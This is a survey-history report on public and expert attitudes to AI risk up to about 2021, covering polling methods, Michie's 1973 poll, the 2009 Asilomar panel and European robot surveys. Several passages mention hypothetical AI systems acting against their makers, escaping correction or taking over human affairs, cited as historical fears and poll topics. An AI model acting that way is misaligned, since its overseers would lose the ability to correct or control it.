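# Public and expert attitudes toward AI risk before the early 2020s

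## What was being asked, and how opinion about AI was measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to make machines do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or playing chess. Pollsters and academics have asked about its dangers since the early 1970s, first surveying small groups of computer scientists and, from the 2010s, large samples of the public. The answers up to about 2021 are hard to reconcile. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, who ranked the harmful consequences of AI near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks, although 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Many AI researchers similarly dismissed talk of catastrophe in public but gave it a non-negligible probability when asked for an estimate.

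From here on, this report uses separate words for the two halves of that American result. Concern means ranking AI among the things that worry a person or that call for action now. Suspicion means distrust of AI, or an expectation of harm from it, that a person voices when asked. Pollsters do not make this distinction. In November 2021 Pew Research Center (2022), a US polling organisation, asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 37% chose "more concerned than excited". Pew raised the subject itself and offered no other worries for comparison, so the 37% measures suspicion.

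*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the polling, points out another problem with the everyday word "concerned". People who say they are very concerned about an AI risk may think it is likely, or may only mean that it would be terrible if it happened. It is also usually unclear whether they are thinking of their own lives or of society.

### What people had in mind

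Someone who tells a pollster that AI is risky could mean any of at least seven things. Machines might take over paid work. Governments and companies might use AI to watch people and combine the data they collect. Armies might use weapons that fire without a human decision. A program that screens job applicants or parole cases might treat one group worse than another. A driverless car might hit someone, or the software that runs a power grid might fail. In the longer term, AI systems might act against their makers' wishes in ways that nobody can correct, which people in the field call loss of control. In the worst case, this would end in human extinction. A person can be sure that machines will take over paid work and still regard extinction by AI as science fiction. Zhang and Dafoe dealt with this by asking about 13 AI problems separately, but many polls of the period had a single question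 about "AI".

In its 2021 survey, Pew asked the 37% of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was job losses, given by 19% of that group, followed by privacy, surveillance and hacking at 16% and the loss of human connection at 12%. Only 8% of the group, or about 3% of all adults, wrote that AI might become too powerful.

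The public also differed from researchers over what AI is. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) cites a 2018 British survey in which a quarter of respondents described AI by talking about robots, and an eight-country study in which 24% of the descriptions called it futuristic, often with a reference to science fiction. This is partly because of the "AI effect", in which people stop counting a technology as AI once it works and becomes ordinary. Most Americans in 2018 did not think that Google Search or Netflix recommendations used AI, so their opinion of "AI" was largely about something they believed they had not yet encountered.

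Opinion could also depend on who was using a system. Zhang cites a 2019 survey in which 59% of US adults accepted facial recognition when police used it to look for threats in public places, and 15% accepted it when advertisers used it to gauge responses to an advertisement. Answers to a general question about AI don't show differences this large.

### Salience

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks against other issues. An attitude is what a person thinks of the issue once it has come to mind. Salience and attitudes can change independently. The traditional measure of salience in the United States is a question the polling company Gallup has asked since the 1940s about what the most important problem facing the country is.

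In analyzing that question, *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) separates how much an issue matters to a person (I) from the distance between what they want and what they are getting (P). An issue can matter to someone without being a problem if things are going as they want, and some problems matter little to them. The issue's weight as a problem is I × P, and people name only the issue for which this product is largest. Their answer therefore depends on other issues too. When a war ends, for example, people name a different problem, even if their view of that problem has not changed.

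People were unlikely to name AI under such a rule before 2022. Most of the machines they feared did not exist, so even a person who cared a good deal about AI could hardly report a wide gap between what they wanted and what they had. Its absence from the answers is not evidence that people approved of it. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not solve this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared answers to the two questions in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found them strikingly similar, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

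The salience of AI has remained low since the early 2020s. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026. Yet when Gallup (2026) asked about the most important problem in each of the first seven months of that year, the share who named the advancement of computers or technology reached 1% only in April. This category is an imperfect stand-in for AI, because a respondent who feared losing a job to a machine may have said "unemployment", but unemployment and jobs together never drew more than 3%.

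### How the form of a question changes the answer

A closed question gives respondents a fixed list of answers, and an open question lets them answer in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment after the 2008 presidential election in which voters were asked which issue had mattered most to them. One group chose from a list of five issues, and another answered without a list. The economy was the choice of 58% of voters with the list and 35% of those without it. In the group without a list, 43% named something not among the five.

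For AI the difference could be far larger. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue kept by a research group that studies the future of AI, includes a survey from the start of the 2020s in which 67% of respondents were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable", one item on a list they were shown. When Pew asked an open question in 2021, about 3% of adults brought up AI being too powerful. The comparison is rough, because the samples and wordings differ and Pew asked for reasons only from people who leaned toward concern. Neither figure is the true level of concern, since both kinds of question have flaws. Open questions miss beliefs that people hold but do not think to mention, and respondents skip them more often, as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains. Closed questions pick up those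 beliefs, but also some that respondents did not hold until they saw the list.

Earlier questions can also affect people's answers. In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% among those who had just given their opinion of President Bush. Pollsters therefore tend to put open questions near the start.

Much of the evidence on attitudes toward AI comes from asking respondents whether they agree or disagree with a statement, a format with a known bias. This bias, called acquiescence, is the tendency "to agree with questions regardless of content" (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015, *Much ado about acquiescence*). According to Pew Research Center, it is stronger among people who know less about the subject and when an interviewer is present. Most people knew little about AI before 2022; in a 2017 Morning Consult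 poll, nearly half of Americans called themselves unfamiliar with it.

In the same poll, as AI Impacts records, 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat (a threat to the survival of the species) and 31% disagreed. Yet 41% called AI safe, against 37% who called it unsafe, and 51% supported more research on it. A year later the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked a different sample about a much weaker claim, and only 32% thought that AI was a threat to humans. The two polls were not a controlled test, but it is hard to believe that half of the country really considered AI a greater threat than nuclear war. The usual remedy for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is to have people choose between two opposed statements. The 82% who wanted careful management in 2018 were also responding to an agree-or-disagree statement,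 so acquiescence may have raised that number too, but the format gives no way to work out by how much.

Surveys also differ in whether they let respondents say they are not sure. In 2021 Pew asked whether designers could build AI programs that make consistently fair decisions in complex situations: 30% thought so, 28% did not and 41% were not sure. Without the third option, most of that 41% would have had to pick a side, and the public would have looked firmly divided when many people had no settled view. A headline can also mislead if it leaves out people who chose a middle option. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risk than benefit in AI and 14% saw more benefit than risk. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but the largest group, at 43%, thought the two were equal.

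A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording a logically equivalent question differently. Pew found in 2005 that 51% of Americans would let doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% would let them assist such patients "in committing suicide". AI researchers also gave later dates for the same machines when they were given a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year.

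### Who answers, and how to average them

The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. A low rate doesn't bias a survey if those who reply hold similar views to those who don't. If willingness to answer is related to opinion, the results will be skewed, and on AI risk they could be skewed in either direction. A researcher who finds the idea of AI risk absurd may delete the invitation, and so may one who is tired of defending the field.

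The results of public polls depend just as much on who is surveyed. Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information for 112 studies of opinion on AI. Of these, 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and another 43% recruited people online without adjusting for who took part.

When a survey asks for a probability, the choice of average can matter more than anything above. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and they answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 7% and 90%. The mean (the total divided by five) is 20%, and the median (the middle answer) is 2%. A newspaper could accurately print either "experts see a one in five chance" or "the typical expert sees a one in fifty chance". The median reflects the ordinary respondent however extreme the highest and lowest answers are, while one very worried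 person can pull up the mean. A single survey may report both kinds of average, as Zhang and Dafoe did when they used means to place the 15 global risks and a median for the public's forecast of advanced AI.

### How one person can hold both views

Faulty questions explain some of the gap between low concern about AI and wide suspicion of it, but careful respondents to a perfect survey could produce the same gap, most simply if they thought the danger was real but distant. The ranking of 15 risks covered the next ten years, and Zhang and Dafoe suggest that Americans may have had substantial worries about the long run without expecting trouble within a decade. Someone who expected AI to cause harm in 2060 could reasonably rank it below extreme weather and still want it monitored.

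Others may have worried little because they expected the harm to fall on someone else. In a 2017 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, 73% of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. In May of that year, only 30% told Pew that a machine was likely to take over their own job in their lifetime.

Ranking risks forces a trade-off, because AI can rise only if something else falls. People can agree that a technology needs careful management without ranking it above anything else, or even disliking it, and most would say the same of medicines. The 82% is therefore weaker evidence of suspicion than it seems, and answers in which people predict a specific harm are better evidence.

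### From 1956 to ChatGPT

The mood in the field changed several times while pollsters were asking these questions. There have been two AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell after promises were not met.

- **1956.** John McCarthy and colleagues hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, the usual date for the founding of AI. Well-funded optimism follows.
- **1973 to about 1980.** The mathematician James Lighthill tells Britain's research funders that the field has not delivered. British and American money dries up in the first AI winter.
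- **Early 1980s.** Companies buy "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and Japan starts a large national computing project.
- **About 1987 to the mid-1990s.** Expert systems prove costly to maintain, the market for specialised AI computers collapses, and a second winter sets in.
- **1997.** IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.
- **2012.** A team at the University of Toronto wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn from examples. A long boom begins.
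- **2016.** AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone can use.

This account stops where it does because of ChatGPT. Before then, most people had answered questions about AI without knowingly having used any. According to McClain and Park, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Their figures cannot establish what caused the jump, but the timing fits ChatGPT's arrival, and by January 2023 Monmouth University found that 60% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems.

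## Two early inquiries among AI researchers: the 1973 poll and the 2009 Asilomar panel

In 1972, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would be as intelligent as an adult human, and how great the risk was of their eventually taking over human affairs. He published the answers the following February in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), so the poll is often dated 1973. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, knew of no other expert survey on the first question until 2005. The second question came up again in 2008, when the field's main scientific society set up a panel to consider it.

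### Promises and warnings before the poll

Michie's respondents had heard the founders of their field make ambitious predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser read such forecasts in context and concluded that later writers often exaggerate them. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexible work in rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had errors elsewhere,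 such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

Some who expected powerful machines also feared them. Turing, the British computing pioneer, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, warned that a machine might act too fast for its makers to step in, so they should be sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and that one could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people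 ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good also guessed when the machine would arrive. In 1962 his guess was 1978, and by 1970 it was about 1994, give or take ten years. This tied the warnings to the same expectation of rapid progress as the promises, so people who had stopped believing the promises had little reason to listen to the warnings. A missed date does not refute Wiener's argument or Good's, though, because neither requires the machine to arrive soon.

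Other people doubted that the machines were coming at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that human intelligence depends on intuition and a sense of context that the programs of the day could not capture, so their early successes on simple problems would not extend far. Half a century later, Muehlhauser judged these criticisms largely correct and found that AI researchers had hardly replied to them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, addressed the fear of a machine takeover directly in 1963 and thought the problem was "a long way in the future", if people ever had to face it.

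### What the computer scientists answered

Michie printed the timelines only as a graph, and later writers have reproduced the numbers differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list them as percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, and nothing in Michie's article accounts for the missing 38%. The figures are probably numbers of people, since 62 is close to the 67 who took part. If so, 29% of the 62 chose twenty years or less, 31% chose fifty and 40% chose longer. Muehlhauser gives 27%, 32% and 42% for the same groups, based on a table that other researchers printed in 1973.

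The median answer was fifty years in both sets of figures. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost all later surveys had found a shorter expected wait, typically thirty to forty years. The poll's options were widely spaced, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have chosen fifty. Even so, the poll doesn't fit the common claim that AI researchers have always thought success was twenty years away. That claim is based mostly on published forecasts, and optimists had more reason to publish theirs.

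About half of those who replied called the risk of an AI takeover "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not say how many people skipped the question, what counted as a takeover, or how likely a "substantial" risk was supposed to be. Because he raised the subject himself, the answers show whether respondents saw a risk when asked, not whether they were already worried about it. Most respondents also expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

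By head count, 71% of respondents chose fifty years or longer as the time until adult-level machines, and about half of those who answered the other question saw at least a substantial risk of takeover. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of them saw a serious danger in machines they thought were half a century or more away.

### A villa on Lake Como

Archives have since shown that Michie ran the poll himself, which AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found that Michie had already used the same questionnaire in June 1972, at a conference he organised at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Ten men attended, nearly all of them from AI research or the computer industry, along with a Scottish banker whom Michie had invited as a layman. They filled in the questionnaire on the first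 day and again on the last.

The group's list of dangers included the loss of control over systems too complex to understand, "aids for political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition. Michie's article also describes how city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that ran the electricity, the police and the banks, but that people could no longer fully understand or control. He suggested auditing computer programs and teaching people how to use such systems. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held that it was "too early to speculate", and the statement the group signed put off any action until machine intelligence had developed further. Michie tried to arrange a second conference for 1974, 1975 and then 1976, but failed each time to find the money and the participants.

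Powell calls the group's claim that it was too early "disingenuous", since the group had just spent days speculating, and sees fear for research funds as one motive. In 1971 Michie had described the conference to its sponsor entirely in terms of threats. An official review then began to endanger his grants, and the group's later report gave benefits about as much space as threats. This timing fits Powell's explanation but doesn't prove it. McCarthy, at least, had another reason to wait, because he expected AI to help people foresee the consequences of their policies.

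### The Lighthill report and the cost of large claims

James Lighthill wrote the review. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Michie's department was already quarrelling over administration and access to computers when the Science Research Council, which had helped pay for the department, began to worry that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised. The council wanted an outsider's opinion, and Lighthill gave his after two months of reading and conversation. The council published his survey with comments from four specialists, including Michie, in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

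Lighthill argued that AI was hardly a single field. Some researchers were automating particular tasks in industry, defence and science, and others were using computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both groups had made respectable progress, though often less than they had hoped. The building of general-purpose robots, Michie's speciality, was supposed to join the two, but Lighthill found its results even more disappointing and the reasons for funding it hard to identify. He suspected that part of the attraction was the public's old fascination with artificial people, from Frankenstein to modern science fiction. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy noted that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers.

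An introduction later added to the report describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Historians disagree about how far the damage spread. Muehlhauser cites one, Nils Nilsson, who counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years because government and industry kept paying for practical applications. But these applications had narrow purposes, and people rarely talked about machines with general intelligence anymore. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

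Researchers were open about their embarrassment. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984, when companies were spending heavily on expert systems, he chaired a discussion in which senior colleagues urged the field to restrain itself, and he used the phrase "AI Winter" for the disaster that might follow if it did not. Anyone who warned about superhuman machines first had to claim that such machines were possible, and that claim had got the field into trouble. It is hard to tell how much of the silence was caution and how much was a change of mind. The problems had turned out to be harder than people expected, and researchers who no longer expected such machines had no reason to warn about them.

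### The vote at Dartmouth in 2006

A 2006 vote gives some idea of how far expectations had fallen. It took place at AI@50, a conference Dartmouth College held for the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding workshop. The organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". In the unpublished results, which Müller and Bostrom obtained, 50 of the 123 voters (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Only nine expected it within 25 years. The voters included many prominent AI researchers, as well as graduate students with military research funding and a few theoreticians.

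By this measure, 81% of the room put human-level machines more than fifty years off or ruled them out, while about 40% of Michie's respondents chose more than fifty years. Part of the difference comes from how the questions were posed. Michie's graph has no "never", and "every other aspect" of human intelligence is a very high bar, which a voter might take to include emotions or consciousness. The same audience also voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought by machine. Only 15 of 110 voters (14%) answered "never", so many of those who gave that answer to the first question were probably objecting to the word "every".

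### The panel on long-term AI futures

Two years later Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), decided that AI researchers should say something about the fears surrounding their field. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had been telling a large audience that a "singularity", a sudden transformation of human life by superhuman machines, was near. Others expected the same machines to be catastrophic. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists them among 25 participants, along with Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz.

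The panel worked in three groups. One looked at the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, another at problems expected sooner, and the last at law and ethics. After months of email and telephone calls, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. AI researchers were not under the pressure the biologists had faced, with a moratorium on some experiments already in force. Horvitz and Selman (2009) remarked in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that scientists in the field openly called its progress somewhat disappointing.

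Their interim report, issued that August, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on pace and control suggested telling people outside the field that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the full range of behaviour of complex systems, so that fewer would behave unexpectedly. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and technical work to clarify how likely one was and how it might turn out.

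These recommendations are in tension, because the panel proposed to reassure the public about a probability that some of its members wanted to investigate. A person can reasonably think something unlikely and still want to study it, but Horvitz and Selman did not give the reasons for the scepticism, so outsiders could not judge it. They also published no vote and no probabilities, so readers cannot know how much disagreement the word "overall" covers. Michie's poll, though crude, had shown how opinions divided. There was some disagreement on the panel. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who knew several of the members, wrote in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009), that one of them, David McAllester, thought machines could out-think people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually.

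Most of the panel's other proposals addressed more immediate problems. The members wanted AI methods that protect people's privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning and smoothly return control to a person, and early work against malicious software that learns about its victims. The lawyers asked, among other things, who would be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. The chairs promised a final report, but the text reprinted in a 2012 book was still the interim version, titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

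### How the New York Times reported it

Six of the members presented highlights in July 2009 at IJCAI, a large AI conference in California. Ten days later, before the interim report was out, the New York Times brought the story to the general public in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The article began with robots, unstoppable computer viruses and Predator drones, and described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and as debating limits on research. The caption under a photograph of a robot plugging itself in read "Servant now, master later?" The article did not mention until the sixth paragraph that the researchers "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences.

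The article was more accurate than its headline. It covered the members' worries about jobs, crime and weapons, and quoted one of them, Tom Mitchell, who came away wanting to speak out more, chiefly about the personal data that companies and others were collecting. Still, a panel convened partly to calm people had produced a front-page story about frightened scientists, which Fortnow compared to bad science fiction. A researcher who saw this could easily conclude that it was safer not to discuss the subject with reporters. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) found that the newspaper's coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, but they could not establish why.

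### The reassurances of 2016

Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that Stanford University's project of the same name, which is meant to review the field at intervals for a century, grew out of the Asilomar panel. Peter Stone, a member of that panel, led the group that wrote the project's first report, published in September 2016. By then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought the danger of superintelligent AI to a much wider audience. Stone's group found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with lasting goals of their own. In October the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which accepted the prevailing expert view that general AI was at least decades away and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence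 "should have little impact on current policy".

These were good answers to the fear that robots were about to rise up, but Wiener and Good worried that people might not know how to control a very capable machine by the time they built one. That could happen even if the machine is decades away. If it is forty years away and learning to control it takes thirty, the work has to start within ten years. To answer this worry, Stone's group would have needed to argue that control will be easy, that there will be plenty of warning, or that nobody will ever build the machine.

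White House officials did offer an argument of this kind. They held that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the long-term fears were justified, because the best preparation was to deal with AI's existing safety, security and privacy problems and pay for some longer-term research. This is a serious answer to the question of what to do now, but it depends on the assumption that methods for keeping today's systems safe will also work on far more capable ones. People who expect the hardest problems to appear only once a machine can outwit its supervisors will not accept that assumption.

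A judgement that something is not imminent can also become outdated quickly. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the 2009 panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action", and that warnings from outside the field had seemed too alarmist. By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

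## European surveys on robots and AI, 2012 to 2017, and the world poll of 2019

The European Commission surveyed the public about robots in early 2012, late 2014 and March 2017, using special editions of Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Interviewers spoke face to face with people aged 15 and over in every member state, in the respondent's own language. Many of the questions stayed nearly the same, so we can compare European opinion over five years.

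In its introduction, the European Commission's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012) calls robotics a key technology for Europe's competitiveness, objects to public "misconceptions and fears", and gives improving the image of robots as a reason for studying opinion. The survey accordingly asked where robots should and should not work, which tasks respondents would accept from one, and when they expected robots to do housework. It did not ask about machines escaping human control. A British Science Association survey did raise a danger of that kind, and 36% of the British public said that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016).

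In the first two waves, the general questions were about robots alone. Interviewers first defined a robot as a machine that can help people with everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction". Their examples were a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner, and search and rescue after a disaster, all of them useful. In 2017 the Commission changed the general statements to refer to "robots and artificial intelligence". The change may have had little effect on answers, at least for the statement about careful management. When Zhang and Dafoe used that statement in the United States in 2018, people answered much the same whether it named AI, robots or both.

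Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) compares the first two waves. The 2017 percentages are calculated from the changes listed in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025).

| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the general questions | Robots | Robots | Robots and AI |
| People interviewed | 26,751 | 27,801 | 27,901 |
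| Have a positive view overall | 70% | 64% | 61% |
| Agree that they need careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| Agree that they are good for society | 76% | 72% | 68% |
| Agree that they steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Approval fell steadily, while the other two beliefs hardly changed. Between 2012 and 2014, the share with a positive view of robots fell in every country except Malta.

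Only 12% of respondents had ever used a robot by 2012. According to a European Commission memo (2012), 88% of people with some experience of robots viewed them positively, against 68% of those without. By 2014, approval had fallen to 82% among people with experience and 60% among the rest. The share of users had risen only from about one in eight to one in seven, which alone would have raised overall approval by less than half a percentage point. Experience may not be what made users favourable, since people who already like robots are more likely to buy one.

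Like Americans in 2017, Europeans expected the harm to fall on other people. In the 2014 wave, 70% agreed that robots steal jobs. But only a little over a third thought a robot could ever do even part of their own job, according to Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of Commission slides.

### Which uses people accepted

In 2012, support for robots was strongest for work that is too hard or dangerous for people, such as space exploration and manufacturing. Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) describes "outright opposition" to robots that take care of people. Respondents would have felt very uncomfortable leaving a child or an elderly parent with a robot, and were reluctant to have one walk their dog.

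The most careful analysis of the series is by two psychologists, Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?* They pooled all three waves, which gave them 80,396 respondents in 27 countries (they left out Croatia, which joined the Union only in 2013). Respondents had rated how comfortable they would feel with particular uses, and Gnambs and Appel put the ratings on a scale from 0, totally uncomfortable, to 9, totally comfortable. The averages were:

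| Use | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot providing care and company to elderly or infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| A robot performing a medical operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Work was the only use of robots that had scored above the midpoint of 4.5, and by 2017 its score had fallen below that. Nearly all of the drop came after 2014. Comfort with robots in surgery and with driverless cars rose slightly from a very low level.

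Gnambs and Appel express these changes as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. For robots at work, d was −0.30. They also combined people's overall views of robots with their responses to two favourable statements into a general score, again from 0 to 9, which fell from 6.20 to 5.79 (d = −0.21). Deliberate attempts to change people's attitudes in the field achieve about 0.22 on average and rarely more than 0.33. Without any campaign against robots, Europeans' attitudes toward them had worsened about as much as an effective campaign might have achieved.

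The questions behind the general score changed from robots alone to "robots and artificial intelligence" in 2017, a weakness that Gnambs and Appel do not list among the study's limits. The change cannot explain the whole decline, because the score had already fallen by 0.19 of its eventual 0.41 points by 2014.

Fortunati, Lugano and Manganelli (2019) report in *European Perceptions of Autonomous and Robotized Cars* that the share of Europeans who would be comfortable travelling in a driverless car rose from 35% in 2014 to 39% in 2017. This counts everyone who answered 5 or more on a scale from 1 to 10, so it includes people just below the middle. They also report that 27% of men and 16% of women were comfortable in 2014. Those figures cannot average 35%, so they must use a stricter cut-off, by which only about one European in five was comfortable.

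### Who was wary, and why opinion cooled

Men viewed robots more favourably than women (d = 0.21), and three extra years of education made almost as much difference. White-collar workers were slightly more favourable than manual workers, but age hardly mattered. These differences are averages over the three waves. Each wave drew a fresh sample, so the surveys could not identify who changed their minds.

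The change is easier to see when countries are compared. Opinion of robots fell most in countries that had been enthusiastic, such as Sweden (d = −0.41) and Denmark (d = −0.28), and barely changed in Italy or Portugal. Swedes and Danes still liked robots more than most Europeans did in 2017. Gnambs and Appel had expected attitudes to be more hostile where unemployment was high, but they were, if anything, slightly more favourable there. Attitudes were also more favourable in countries with older populations. Gnambs and Appel suggest that these countries need robots to make up for a shortage of carers, which is plausible, although most respondents were uncomfortable with robots providing care.

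They offer two main explanations for the decline, and the data are not enough to decide between them. One is news coverage. From about 2013, forecasters published large estimates of how many jobs machines might take, and journalists and documentary makers repeated them. The timing fits, since comfort with robots at work fell mostly after 2014. But the share of Europeans who believed that robots steal jobs rose by only two points in the same period. If the coverage had an effect, it probably made a familiar belief feel more personal rather than persuading many new people of it.

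The other explanation is that people find a technology with both benefits and dangers attractive while it is far off, and notice the dangers more as it gets closer. If so, distance had kept fears about AI low. But driverless cars were also getting closer in these years, with Waymo testing them on roads without a safety driver in 2017, and people became more comfortable with them.

### What agreement about "careful management" can show

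The best-known result in the series is that roughly nine in ten respondents agreed that robots, and later robots and AI, are "technologies that require careful management". The statement is hard to reject because it does not specify who would manage the technologies, how they would do it, or what anyone would have to give up. Both a factory owner who only wants staff to follow the operating instructions and a person who wants a ban on autonomous weapons could agree with it.

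Wanting robots carefully managed is compatible with thinking they are good for society, and in 2012 most respondents held both views. Since 91% agreed with the first statement and 76% with the second, at least 67% must have agreed with both. The favourable statement also gave a reason, that robots help people do their jobs or carry out daily tasks at home, so respondents who wanted to disagree had to dispute the reason as well.

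Acquiescence must have raised the total somewhat. If it explained most of the agreement, though, agreement should be highest among people who know least about the subject, and the detailed results that the European Commission published for 2024 show nearly the opposite. Agreement was 97% in Finland, 95% in Sweden and 94% in Denmark, all countries where people view robots favorably, and lowest in Romania, at 67%. People with more education were also more likely to agree. The answer is therefore unlikely to have been mere politeness toward the interviewer, and just as unlikely to have expressed fear.

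The statement about jobs is better evidence of suspicion because it names a specific harm. The loaded verb "steal" seems to have made little difference, since 74% also agreed in 2017 with the more neutral claim that more jobs would disappear than appear. Acquiescence is harder to rule out for this statement. In 2024, 60% of people who had stayed in education until 20 or later agreed that robots and AI steal jobs, compared with about 70% of those who had left earlier. Less educated people may be more likely to agree with statements in general, or their jobs may be easier to automate.

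None of these questions measures concern, because a respondent could agree that robots steal jobs and need careful management without giving robots any further thought.

The management statement is so vague that people can read their own priorities into it. The European Commission's press release *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) states that 84% of Europeans think AI requires careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". Respondents had agreed only that AI requires careful management, though large majorities did support privacy and transparency rules at work in answer to separate questions.

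### The World Risk Poll of 2019

Two years after the third European wave, the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and Gallup put a question about AI to 154,195 people in 142 countries. Their interviewers worked by telephone or face to face between May 2019 and January 2020. They asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence", and whether these would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country in the next 20 years. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, broke down the answers by region:

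| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Don't know | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| North America | 41% | 47% | 0% | 12% |
| Africa | 41% | 31% | 12% | 16% |
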